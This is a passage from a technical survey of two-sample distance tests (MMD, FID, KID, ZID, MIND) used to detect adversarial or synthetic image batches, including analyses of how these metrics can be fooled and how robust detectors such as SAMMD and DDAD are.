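The test uses this embedding because the classifier computes its answer from it. An attack therefore cannot change the answer without changing the embedding. Gao and colleagues measured the MMD between genuine and adversarial images at five layers of one network and found larger differences in the deeper layers. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the genuine images formed clear clusters by class, but the adversarial images did not.

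### Tuning the kernel for test power

The kernel has three adjustable numbers: ε₀ and the two bandwidths. Choosing them to make the MMD as large as possible would be a mistake, because a kernel that gives a large distance may also give one that varies widely from sample to sample. Gao and colleagues instead maximise the ratio

J = MMD² / σ

where σ measures how much the estimate of the squared MMD varies when the two distributions differ. The ratio comes from a formula for test power. With n images in each set, and leaving out a constant that allows for dependence between images, the power is approximately

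Φ(√n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ))

Here r sets the test's rejection threshold, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. As n grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so for large n the kernel with the highest ratio has the highest power.

Suppose one kernel gives a squared MMD of 0.02 with σ = 0.5, and another gives 0.01 with σ = 0.1. With 500 images in each set, the first term is about 0.9 for the first kernel and 2.2 for the second. The second kernel is the better detector even though its squared MMD is only half as large.

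The true MMD and σ are unknown, so the program estimates both from training images. It then adjusts the three numbers step by step to increase the estimated ratio.

### Dependent images and the wild bootstrap

Adversarial examples made from the same photograph are not independent. Gao and colleagues also found dependence among adversarial versions of the classifier's own training images, which had helped determine the classifier that the attack exploited. When they ran an ordinary MMD test on pairs of samples drawn from the same collection of dependent adversarial images, it wrongly detected a difference more often than its 5% threshold allowed.

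Gao and colleagues computed a dependence score for genuine and adversarial images. At the usual perturbation bound of 8/255, the score was only about 2% higher for adversarial images. At 20/255, the largest bound they tried, it was 13% to 14% higher.

The wild bootstrap, a technique also used for time series, replaces the shuffling. The images stay in their sets, and the program multiplies their contributions to the MMD by random weights:

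Wₜ = e^(−1/l) · Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · eₜ

Each eₜ is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each weight keeps part of the previous one, so neighbouring images receive correlated weights, and the constant l sets how far along the list the correlation extends. The program subtracts each set's average weight from the weights in that set, recomputes the distance with the resulting weights, and repeats this many times. It then calculates the p-value from these distances instead of the ones obtained by shuffling. In the experiments on dependent adversarial images, this brought the type I error back to its normal level.

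A defender needs this correction less than the experiments suggest. False alarms occur only when the suspect images are genuine, and Gao and colleagues assume that genuine images are independent. When the suspect images are adversarial, rejecting the null hypothesis is correct even if the images depend on one another. The correction matters more for genuine images that are related, such as frames from one video.

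Their chosen setting also barely accounts for dependence. They tried eight values of l and kept 0.2, which brought the type I error on genuine images closest to 5%. At that value, the correlation between neighbouring weights is e^(−5), or about 0.007, so the weights are practically independent.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Gao and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 classifiers and kept only adversarial examples whose originals the classifier had labelled correctly. The main comparison used sets of 500 images and a perturbation bound of 8/255. The six attacks were the fast gradient sign method, two iterative versions of it, Carlini and Wagner's attack, AutoAttack (a combination of several attacks), and Square, which needs only the classifier's output scores.

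SAMMD had higher power than six existing two-sample tests against all six attacks. It also had the highest power at every perturbation bound from 6/255 to 20/255. The existing tests included the Gaussian test from 2017, a version of it with a tuned bandwidth, and a test whose kernel is a neural network trained on pixels. The last two still had lower power than SAMMD when given the wild bootstrap, so the classifier's embedding accounts for much of the improvement.

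SAMMD's type I error, or false alarm rate, stayed close to the 5% threshold on genuine CIFAR-10 images. It was 5.3% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. Gao and colleagues also built two tests from features popular in single-image detectors, but dropped them from the comparison of power because both raised far too many false alarms. They attribute the false alarms to features that respond to any perturbation.

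The embeddings can come from a network other than the one the attacker targeted. SAMMD still detected the attack when it used embeddings from one of the two networks and the attacker had targeted the other. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others.

They also mixed genuine photographs into the adversarial sets in proportions from 0% to 100%. SAMMD did much better than the other tests on these mixtures, but dilution weakens every MMD test. For a fixed kernel, the squared MMD is proportional to the square of the adversarial share. If one suspect image in ten is adversarial, the squared MMD is a hundredth of its value for a wholly adversarial set. Chance variation in the estimate is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of images, so a test needs roughly 100 times as many images to make up for the dilution.

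### Training the kernel on part of the suspect set

SAMMD needs suspect images to train its kernel as well as to run the test. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues trained the kernel on 500 genuine and 500 adversarial images, then ran the test on other images from the same two sources. A test on sets of 500 therefore requires 1,000 suspect images. They also report good results with test sets of 10 to 100 images, but they still trained the kernel on 500 suspect images first.

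The defender can tune the kernel without knowing which images are adversarial. The defender splits the suspect set at random, tunes the kernel on one part and runs the test on the other. If all the images are genuine, the kernel picks up only accidental differences that the second part does not share, so the false-alarm rate stays under control. If they are adversarial, tuning adapts the kernel to the attack, even if the defender has never seen it before. The defender has to repeat the tuning for every new suspect set. On one graphics card, tuning the kernel and running 100 tests took about 12.5 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the Gaussian test.

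The method suits a company that has bought a large batch of labelled images. Gao and colleagues describe a company that hires annotators to collect training data, and a competitor that bribes some of them to add adversarial examples. The company can test each annotator's images separately if the annotator has supplied enough of them. A service that must give a result after every upload cannot use the method in this form.

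They also argue that the test resists an attacker who knows how it works, mainly because retraining produces the final kernel only after the attacker has submitted the images. In their trial, the test still detected adversarial examples designed to evade it. These examples also fooled the classifier less often, 61% or 89% of the time depending on the version of the attack, compared with 100% for ordinary adversarial examples. The trial is encouraging but limited, because the same people designed both the test and the attack.

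### Gradient attacks on medical scans

Konz and colleagues tested whether their radiomic distance, which compares scans through hand-defined measurements of brightness and texture, rises when someone attacks a diagnostic classifier. They used seven collections: MRI scans of the brain, breast and prostate, CT scans of the brain, and X-rays of the chest, the knee and various bones and joints. For each collection, they trained two kinds of network on 1,750 images to make a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a brain scan shows a bleed. The same images served as the reference set.

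They then attacked 750 test images with the fast gradient sign method at several strengths, the weakest of which changed each pixel by 1/255. They tested whether the attack increased the distance to the reference set, and whether stronger attacks increased it further. The radiomic distance separated attacked from unaltered scans in almost all cases, and it typically rose with attack strength.

Konz and colleagues compared it with other distances, including FID, KID and CMMD. It usually led nearly all of them at 1/255, but this lead is hard to interpret because the plots rescale each distance to run from 0 to 1 over its own range of values. A distance that barely changed would fill the plot as fully as one that changed a lot. The curves show whether FID, KID and CMMD rose or fell and at which strengths, but not whether a rise was large compared with chance variation.

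The attacked scans were also altered copies of the 750 unaltered ones, so both sets showed the same patients and anatomy. A hospital that receives suspect scans has no unaltered copies, so it would have to decide whether the distance is unusually high for 750 scans of different patients. Konz and colleagues did not run a two-sample test to determine this, and they did not report type I error or test power. They also did not test other attacks or an attacker who knew about the distance.

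### Detection followed by denoising

Rejecting a suspect batch discards any genuine images in it, and even an adversarial example contains most of the information in the original. *DDAD* (Distributional-Discrepancy-based Adversarial Defense; Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that repairs suspect batches instead.

The defence starts from a bound on how often a classifier can be wrong:

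error rate on adversarial examples ≤ error rate on genuine images + d₁

Here d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. Zhang and colleagues proved the bound for classifiers with two classes, assuming that an attack never changes an image's correct label. If a classifier is wrong on 6% of genuine images and on all adversarial ones, d₁ must be at least 0.94. If an attacker reduced d₁ to 0.2, the same classifier would be wrong on at most 26% of adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why an attacker who evades a distributional detector becomes less able to mislead the classifier.

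The explanation has a gap because the detector does not measure d₁. Zhang and colleagues use the MMD instead, since there is no reliable way to estimate d₁ from samples. Two distributions can have a tiny MMD under a particular kernel and still be far apart in d₁, so an attacker who lowers only the MMD may still cause just as many errors.

Building the defence takes two stages. The first tunes the same type of kernel as SAMMD for test power, using genuine images and adversarial examples from a single type of attack. The second trains a denoiser, a network that takes in an altered picture and returns a cleaned one. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to adversarial examples, pass them through the denoiser, and adjust it to reduce

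MMD²(genuine images, denoised images) + α · classification loss

with α = 0.01. The first term pulls the cleaned images towards the genuine distribution. The second penalises wrong labels, since a set of clean-looking pictures with the wrong labels would be useless.

In use, the program computes the squared MMD between an incoming batch and a set of genuine images held out of training. If the value is below a threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, the denoiser cleans every image in the batch first. Unlike SAMMD, this defence needs no suspect images for training, but its kernel is fixed, so an attacker can learn exactly what it is.

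The table compares the defence with the strongest competing methods in the paper. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from adversarial examples. Purification uses a generative model to clean every image. Each figure is the percentage of images that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Images and bound | Defence | Genuine images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | DDAD | 94.2 | 67.5 |
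| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 87.5 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Purification | 90.2 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DDAD | 78.6 | 53.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training | 64.0 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Purification | 70.7 | 42.2 |

Zhang and colleagues say the attack on DDAD takes the whole defence into account. In their printed algorithm, each step changes the images to increase both the classification loss and the MMD. An attacker who wanted the batch to pass as genuine would reduce the MMD, so the figures may overstate how well the defence withstands such an attacker.

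The detector contributes less to security than readers might infer from the table. With the denoiser alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.1% for genuine images and 71.8% for attacked ones. Adding the detector raised accuracy on genuine images by nine points but lowered it on attacked images by four. The detector helps by sparing genuine images from unnecessary cleaning, and the loss on attacked images probably comes from batches that it wrongly lets through.

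Accuracy can also be sensitive to the threshold. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images hardly changed as the threshold rose from 0.05 to 0.7, but on ImageNet it fell from 53.75% at a threshold of 0.025 to 0.46% at 0.03, presumably because the attacked batches then passed as genuine. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.02. They note that smaller perturbations bring the two distributions closer, so an attacker who uses less than the permitted 4/255 might go undetected.

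The defence works on batches of 100 images. When Zhang and colleagues varied the batch size from 10 to 110, performance was stable only above 100. For a service that receives single images, they propose a queue that holds images until enough have arrived, for example 50. The wait may be short when traffic is heavy, but the queue also mixes images from different users. The defence makes one decision for the whole batch, so if a batch contains both genuine and adversarial images, it either cleans the genuine ones needlessly or lets the adversarial ones through.

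Mixing genuine and adversarial images in a batch lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10. When 30% of each batch was adversarial, the classifier labelled 81.8% of all images correctly. The figure would have been 86.2% if genuine and adversarial images had each kept the accuracy they had in unmixed batches.

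## Testing a set of images for synthetic generation

A thousand images from the same generator can be detectable as synthetic even when a single one gives a detector almost no evidence. If a generator produces some feature slightly too often, one image with that feature is weak evidence, but counting the feature over many images reveals the excess. Two papers on machine-written text state this mathematically, and their results hold for any two distributions, including those of photographs and generated images.

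### What a single image can reveal

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of images. It is half the quantity d₁ in the error bound behind DDAD, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For example, if 50% of photographs and 60% of generated images have a slightly smooth background, and no other property separates the two groups better, the TV is 0.1.

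If a detector judges images one at a time, the share of generated images it catches can exceed the share of photographs it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. With a TV of 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of photographs catches at most 11% of generated images. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, as Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues note in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023).

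They use this limit to bound the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random photograph. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On a plot of the catch rate against the false-alarm rate, a detector's curve can rise at most TV above the diagonal, and it can never rise above 1. The area under the highest possible curve gives the bound:

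AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.1, the upper bound on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Even the best detector can fall short of the bound. For example, if real and generated images differ only in one measurement, and its values form bell curves of equal width for the two groups, a TV of 0.1 allows an AUROC of only about 0.57.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) to shrink as generators improve. Their evidence comes partly from GPT-2, an early language model. They sorted its vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation feasible, and found that the estimated TV from human writing fell as the model grew. Nobody can calculate the TV for full-size images, because there are too many possible pictures. But a working detector provides a lower limit, since the TV must be at least the detector's catch rate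 minus its false-alarm rate.

### What a larger set adds

A tester who receives 1,000 images can count how many have smooth backgrounds. The count would be about 500 for photographs and about 600 for generated images, so the tester classifies the set as generated if the count is above 550. The chance of misclassifying either kind of set is below 0.1%.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, apply the same count to any two distributions. By the definition of TV, some property is more common in one distribution than in the other by exactly that amount. The tester counts how many of the n samples have it and puts the threshold halfway between the two expected counts. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it caps each of the two error probabilities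 at exp(−n·TV²/2), so the total variation distance between whole sets of n images is at least

1 − 2·exp(−n·TV²/2)

With a TV of 0.1 and 1,000 images, the formula gives 1 − 2e⁻⁵, or about 0.99, so there is a test whose two error probabilities add up to little more than 1%. With 100 images, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. The number of images needed grows with 1/TV², so a TV of 0.01 would require 100,000 images for the same guarantee.

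In one experiment on text, a simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 when it classified one sample at a time and 0.97 when it classified two samples from the same source together. A second independent sample would normally help less. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The same texts may have appeared in many pairs, which could explain part of the gain.

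The guarantee assumes that the images are independent, but ten variations on one prompt are not. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that more images are required when the groups of related images are larger or the dependence is stronger.

It also assumes the best possible test, which compares how probable the whole set is under each distribution. That test requires exact knowledge of both distributions, which no fixed distance uses. In the earlier example, the suspect set was drawn from a stock of 10,000 genuine images. The TV between the stock and the genuine distribution is practically 1, because a new photograph is almost never one of those 10,000. A tester with a copy of the stock could recognise the source from a single image, but without the copy no test on 100 images can do so reliably. When the TV is large, the distances in use need far more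 images than the theory suggests. MIND, for example, needed 5,000 per set to recognise a diffusion model's output.

The distributions also have to stay the same while the tester collects samples. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that writers adapt to AI tools and that people edit machine-generated passages. Photographs retouched with generative tools are similarly part real and part generated.

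### One measurement on 17 generators

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SlopeGuard*, compared sets of images using one number per image, the spectral slope. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns that range from coarse to fine, and the coarse ones are usually the strongest. The spectral slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of each pattern's strength against its fineness. A more negative slope means that strength drops faster as the patterns get finer.

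They compared 1,000 images from each of 17 generators, mostly from 2023 or earlier, with the same 1,000 photographs. A permutation test with 9,999 shuffles found a significant difference for 16 of the generators after correction for 17 tests. All 16 had a more negative median slope than the photographs. Each of the 16 had a p-value of 0.0001 before the correction, the smallest that 9,999 shuffles allow, so the p-values do not show how large the differences were.

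The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance measures the size of the difference. It is the largest gap, at any threshold, between the shares of the two sets that fall below that threshold. The distance was 0.890 for Glide, 0.554 for DALL-E 2, 0.338 for Midjourney, 0.330 for SDXL, 0.132 for ADM and 0.104 for Wukong. For VQDM, the one generator that passed the test, it was 0.042. The distance between two sets of 1,000 images from the same source exceeds 0.06 about 5% of the time, so 0.042 is well within the range expected by chance.

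Wukong is close to the worked example with a TV of 0.1. The best threshold on its slope would flag generated images at a rate only about 10 percentage points higher than photographs. That difference is nearly useless for judging a single upload, but it was unmistakable over 1,000 images. It is small because one slope captures so little about a picture. A trained detector in the same paper, which combines the slope with CLIP embeddings, reached 99.7% accuracy on Wukong.

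The results also depend on how the images are processed. The main comparison used images reassembled from selected 32-by-32-pixel patches. With the original images, all 17 generators differed significantly from the photographs, but the difference in medians changed direction for Midjourney, SDXL, Wukong and two others. For these five generators, a rule that flags sets with unusually negative slopes would therefore work on only one of the two versions.

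The choice of reference photographs also affected which generators were detectable. When Fu and colleagues took the photographs from the same benchmark folders as each generator's images, VQDM became detectable and GauGAN stopped being detectable. File format could also have explained the differences, since about two thirds of the shared photographs were JPEG files and nearly all the generators' images were PNG files. In comparisons limited to files of the same format, all 17 generators were detectable. A defender still needs reference photographs that resemble the genuine part of the suspect set.

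### Distances from recent generators to photographs

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024) reports an FID of 11.84 for ADM, a diffusion model. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because two sets of genuine images also have an FID above zero. The paper also reports a marked difference between the DINOv2 embeddings of generated and natural images, even within a single class. Across generators, its single-image detector's performance correlated strongly with the DINOv2 distance.

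In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured a baseline FID of 1.68 between 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and the ImageNet training photographs. They also generated 50,000 images with each of 22 published generators and measured the Fréchet distance to the same training photographs using each of six networks. They divided each result by the corresponding distance for the validation photographs, so a ratio of 1 means the generated images are as far from the training set as the validation photographs are. The table gives the ratios for five generators. SigLIP 2, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions.

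| Generator | Inception | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2 | 1.26 | 7.89 | 16.14 | 17.69 |
| FlowAR-H | 1.00 | 4.68 | 12.75 | 12.49 |
| BAR-L | 0.61 | 3.29 | 6.60 | 5.98 |
| REPA-E | 0.70 | 2.44 | 5.04 | 6.28 |
| RAE-XL | 0.69 | 2.11 | 3.79 | 7.87 |

With Inception features, more than half of the 22 generators were closer to the training set than the validation photographs were. FlowAR-H had the same FID as the photographs, 1.68, so a test based on FID would have no basis for flagging its images. With DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and CLIP features, every generator was at least twice as far from the training set as the photographs were.

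These ratios are good evidence that the distributions differ, but they do not show how many images a defender would need, because Yang and colleagues used 50,000 each time and ran no significance tests. The comparison also favours the defender because all the generators imitated ImageNet and the reference set was ImageNet itself. Someone checking pictures from a general text-to-image service rarely has a reference set with the same mix of subjects.

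A defender may also want to know how a suspect set differs from the reference set. In many diffusion models, raising the guidance setting makes each picture match its label more closely but reduces variety. Chen varied this setting in two generators, DiT-XL/2 and SiT-XL/2, and ZID detected departures from real photographs. In DiT-XL/2, the images were too widely scattered at low guidance and too alike at high guidance. FID and KID cannot distinguish these two faults, since neither changes when the suspect and reference sets are swapped.

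ZID can show which of two image sets is less varied, because the difference it takes between their within-set similarities has a sign. It gives a direction only if a permutation test finds the difference significant and the component statistics that respond agree on the sign. A lack of variety is still weak evidence of synthetic generation, since one photographer's studio portraits would also look too alike compared with a general archive.

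### Generators trained to lower the distance

A program can compute how a small change in a generator's output would affect its FID, so a developer can train a generator to lower it directly. The difficulty used to be sample size. A reliable FID takes tens of thousands of images, while a training step usually handles about a thousand at most. Yang and colleagues solved this by keeping running averages across training steps:

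μ ← 0.999 · μ + 0.001 · μ_batch

M ← 0.999 · M + 0.001 · M_batch

μ is the mean embedding of recently generated images, and M contains the average product of each pair of embedding values. The covariance matrix is M − μμᵀ. Each step computes the FID from these averages but adjusts the generator only through the current batch of 1,024 images. This stage uses the photographs' stored mean and covariance matrix, not the photographs themselves.

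One small generator had an FID of 3.31 before this training. Estimating the FID from only the current batch raised it to 3.84, while using the running averages lowered it to 0.81. After longer training, three larger generators reached 0.72, less than half the value for the validation photographs.

The table uses the same ratios as before to show how the training changed pMF-H, one of those generators. MAE is a network trained to fill in hidden patches of an image.

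| Version of pMF-H | Inception | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP 2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.37 | 5.43 | 6.25 | 15.33 | 11.68 |
| Trained on the Inception distance | 0.43 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 10.81 | 10.27 |
| Trained on the Inception, MAE and SigLIP 2 distances | 0.46 | 1.74 | 0.35 | 2.46 | 5.77 |

Training a generator on the Inception distance alone makes FID useless for detecting its images, but distances under most of the other networks remain large and can even increase. When Yang and colleagues applied this training to JiT-H, the FID fell from 1.97 to 0.72, but the MAE ratio rose from 5.65 to 13.21 and the SigLIP 2 ratio from 11.91 to 20.70. The same training converted JiT-H from a 50-step generator into a single-step one, which may account for some of the increase.

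Switching to an embedding that the developer did not use is a weaker defence than these results suggest. Training pMF-H on three distances reduced its DINOv2 ratio from 5.43 to 1.74 and halved its CLIP ratio, although the training used neither network. CLIP was the most revealing of the five networks after this training, but a developer could include it in future training.

An FID well below that of genuine photographs is suspicious, and a test that checks for unusually low values as well as high ones could flag it. To avoid this, a developer could stop training when the FID reached the value for genuine photographs.

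Yang and colleagues retrained image generators to produce better pictures. In a study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, people preferred the retrained versions of three generators to the originals, but they still preferred real photographs to the best generator. When the researchers pushed the scores harder in a deliberate stress test, one generator reached an FID of 2.09, close to that of the validation photographs, but its pictures got worse, with unnatural colours and obvious artefacts. Its average ratio over the six networks rose from 13.70 before the training to 50.66 after it.

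### Estimating how much of a collection is synthetic

The distance between a collection and the reference set does not by itself determine what share of the collection is synthetic, because a few images that differ greatly can produce the same distance as many that differ slightly.

An analyst can calculate a lower limit on the synthetic share of a collection without knowing anything about the generator. Suppose 50% of the genuine photographs in a reference set have smooth backgrounds, compared with 60% of the images in the collection. If the collection's genuine images resemble the reference set, synthetic images must make up at least (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 20% of the collection, even if every synthetic image has a smooth background. The same percentages give no useful upper limit, because a generator that produces smooth backgrounds 60% of the time could have produced the whole collection.

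Estimating the share itself is possible with a single-image detector whose error rates are known:

synthetic share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

On a benchmark with 25 sources of generated or altered images, the detector by Fu and colleagues wrongly flagged 10.6% of real images and correctly flagged 80.8% of generated or altered ones. If it flagged 20% of a collection, the estimated synthetic share would be (0.20 − 0.106)/(0.808 − 0.106), or about 13%. With 50,000 independent images, chance variation would shift that estimate by only about half a percentage point either way.

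Wrong error rates would affect the estimate much more. If the detector actually flagged 15% of the genuine photographs in this collection, the synthetic share would be under 8%. An unfamiliar generator can also invalidate the estimate. The detector's accuracy on the benchmark's DALL-E 3 images and matching photographs was 45.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing when both classes have equal weight. It therefore flagged the photographs more often than the generated images, so replacing genuine photographs with DALL-E 3 images could lower the estimated synthetic share.

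## How distance scores can be manipulated

A low distance between a suspect set and a reference set can mislead a defender because the statistic may not measure the way in which the two sets of embeddings differ, or because the network may give nearly the same embedding to very different images. An attacker can exploit either weakness, and a better statistic can fix only the first.

### Different distributions at distance zero

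If two distributions have the same mean μ and covariance Σ, the FID between them is zero, because the first term of the formula is ‖μ − μ‖² = 0 and the second is tr(Σ + Σ − 2(ΣΣ)^½) = tr(2Σ − 2Σ) = 0.

Chen proves that for every distribution with finite, nonzero variance, there is a different distribution at FID zero from it. For a non-Gaussian distribution, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one example. For a Gaussian, an example comes from replacing each independent component with a value one standard deviation above or below its mean, with equal probability. The proof applies to any distance that uses only means and covariances.

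The simplest example uses one feature and two distributions. The first is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second takes the values −1 and +1 with equal probability, so its mean is also 0, and its standard deviation is 1 because both values lie exactly 1 from the mean. The FID between them is therefore 0, even though the first distribution can produce any number and the second only two.

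KID is 0 as well. With one feature, its kernel is (xy + 1)³ = 1 + 3xy + 3x²y² + x³y³, and the squared MMD becomes

3(difference in average x)² + 3(difference in average x²)² + (difference in average x³)²

The first three moments, which are the averages of x, x² and x³, are 0, 1 and 0 for both distributions. The average of x⁴ is 3 for the normal distribution and 1 for the other, but a cubic kernel does not use it.

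MMD with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 does detect a difference. The average similarity between two draws from the normal distribution is 1/√3 ≈ 0.5774. Two draws from the other distribution are equal half the time and 2 apart half the time, so their average similarity is (1 + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 0.5677. The average similarity between a draw from one distribution and a draw from the other is e^(−1/4)/√2 ≈ 0.5507. The squared MMD is therefore 0.5774 + 0.5677 − 2 × 0.5507 ≈ 0.044. Shifting the normal distribution by half a standard deviation would give a similar value, 0.047.

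The problem also appears in finite samples. In *Topology Distance*, Horak, Yu and Salimi-Khorshidi (2020) drew five sets of 600 points from a single Gaussian and five from a mixture of two Gaussians with the same mean and variance. FID and KID did not separate the two groups, but their own distance did. It links nearby points and records how clusters merge as the permitted gap between linked points grows.

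### Visual noise with a lower FID than photographs

Chen exploited this weakness with real image files in August 2026. A program adjusted the pixels of 512 random-noise images, each 64 by 64 pixels, until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings came close to those of an ImageNet reference set. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 genuine photographs outside the reference set. KID was practically zero for both sets, so it did not expose the noise either. Repeating the experiment with CIFAR-10 gave an FID of 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for genuine photographs.

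The noise had an advantage because Chen scored it against the same reference photographs it was built to match. Other genuine photographs differ from the reference set by chance, and with 512 images per set, those differences account for their entire score of 58.6. A defender who knew the usual score could flag the noise's 24.7 as suspiciously low.

That check fails if the suspect set comes from a distribution whose mean and covariance match those of the population of genuine images, rather than those of one particular sample. Chen constructed embeddings of this kind that formed two clusters. With 2,000 embeddings per set, their FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for genuine ones. With 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99, so collecting more images would not help a defender who relied on FID.

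The weakness also isn't specific to Inception. Chen fitted a Gaussian to the DINO embeddings of a CIFAR-10 reference set and drew random vectors from it. These samples had a Fréchet distance of 33.9 from the reference set, compared with 76.5 for genuine photographs.

### ZID as a remedy

Chen's alternative, ZID, measures similarity in three ways: with a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth, with the same kernel at 0.175 times that bandwidth, and by ranking each image's nearest neighbours. For each measure, it totals the similarities within the reference set and within the suspect set. It then computes two statistics from these totals, their weighted sum and their difference, which makes six statistics in all. For the two kernels, the weighted sum carries the same information as the MMD.

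The program standardises each statistic using its mean and standard deviation over random shufflings of the images. It then finds the probability of a value at least that extreme under a normal distribution. It sorts the six probabilities from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by 6, the second by 6/2, the third by 6/3 and so on, and keeps the smallest result, q, capped at 1. The ZID score is −ln q.

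Suppose one statistic lies five standard deviations from its expected value and the other five are unremarkable. The probability for the first is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so q is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ and the score is 12.6. The unremarkable statistics cannot cancel the strong one. The bell curve only puts the statistics on a common scale, and the p-value comes from recomputing the whole score after each shuffle.

The noise images had a ZID score of 17.2, compared with 0.86 for genuine photographs, and none of 499 shuffles produced a score as high. Chen treats the resulting p-value of 0.002 as descriptive only, because the noise was tailored to the reference set rather than sampled independently. The score also did not establish whether the noise was more or less varied than the photographs, because the signs conflicted between bandwidths. The noise images were too alike at the median bandwidth but too different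 at the smaller one.

Chen also tested whether each score rises when a change becomes more severe. For each type of change, Chen compared 100 pairs of sets, one mildly altered and one severely. The table covers the five changes on which FID and KID did poorly. It gives the percentage of pairs in which the severely altered set scored higher, where guessing would give 50%.

| Change to the embeddings | FID | KID | ZID |
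|---|---|---|---|
| Less spread | 27 | 64 | 100 |
| Nonlinear relations between features | 45 | 61 | 92 |
| Lopsidedness | 50 | 61 | 100 |
| Heavier or lighter tails | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| Two clusters with the original mean and covariance | 55 | 59 | 83 |

For the other three changes, including a shift of the mean, all three scores ordered at least 98% of pairs correctly.

In a separate experiment on sets of 200 images, ZID detected each of eight types of change in at least 70% of trials. Each of twelve competing methods detected at least one type in 8% of trials or fewer. For four of the eight types, a more specialized method outperformed ZID, so ZID's advantage is the range of changes it can detect. Much of that range comes from the nearest-neighbour ranking. Without this ranking, detection of the two-cluster change fell from 72% to 32%.

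These results are strong evidence that ZID detects differences FID and KID miss, but weaker evidence that it resists attack, because Chen designed the noise images to lower FID and did not try to lower their ZID. An adaptive attacker would also try to manipulate the six statistics.

### Matching moments against a proper distance

A proper distance is zero only when two distributions are identical, so matching the mean and covariance alone cannot reduce it to zero. An MMD with a Gaussian kernel is a proper distance, and so is MIND if it averages over all directions. Berthet and colleagues tested how much this property protects against manipulation.

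One experiment started with 4,096 copies of a single picture and altered them so that the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings nearly matched those of genuine images. The alterations were too small to see, so the set still looked like one picture repeated thousands of times. The table shows how much of each distance remained after the alterations.

| Distance | Share of the original value remaining |
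|---|---|
| FID using only the means | 2.6% |
| FID averaged over random directions | 4.2% |
| FID | 11.2% |
| MMD | 12.2% |
| MIND | 31.1% |

MIND kept nearly three times as large a share of its value as FID, but it still lost more than two thirds, and Berthet and colleagues acknowledge that the attack affects it. MMD did hardly better than FID, even though, like MIND, it is a proper distance. A proper distance guarantees that some difference remains, but that difference may be too small to notice. A defender would also need to know whether the remaining distances exceed those between two genuine sets, which the percentages do not show.

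The one-feature example shows how a proper distance can become almost useless in many dimensions. Suppose each of an image's 2,048 embedding values is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, while each value in the reference set is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each of MIND's random projections of the image embeddings is then a sum of 2,048 small independent terms, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is almost exactly normally distributed. The projections of the two sets therefore have nearly the same distribution, and MIND is close to zero.

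Real embeddings are less regular, but Chen found a comparable weakness in the ordering experiment. MIND ordered 84% of mild and severe pairs correctly on average, but only 51% for its worst type of change. On their worst types, an MMD that combined several bandwidths ordered 57% correctly and ZID ordered 83%.

A proper distance is harder to manipulate than FID, but an attacker can still lower it by minimizing it directly instead of matching moments and hoping that the distance falls. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained generators to reduce an MMD or a sliced Wasserstein distance.

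### Attacks on the embedding network

Better statistics help only if the embeddings reflect what is in the images. Small changes to the pixels can change Inception's embeddings a lot. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) used such changes to both raise and lower FID.

To raise FID, researchers altered genuine photographs so that each embedding moved as far as possible from its original position. They limited the change to 0.01 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5/255, which is less than a third of the usual bound for small photographs. To lower FID, they adjusted images of random noise until each had nearly the same embedding as a particular genuine photograph. The table gives the FID between the resulting images and the original collection.

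| Images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs changed by at most 0.005 | 142 | 3,013 |
| Photographs changed by at most 0.01 | 473 | 7,929 |
| Noise | 9.9 | 1.05 |

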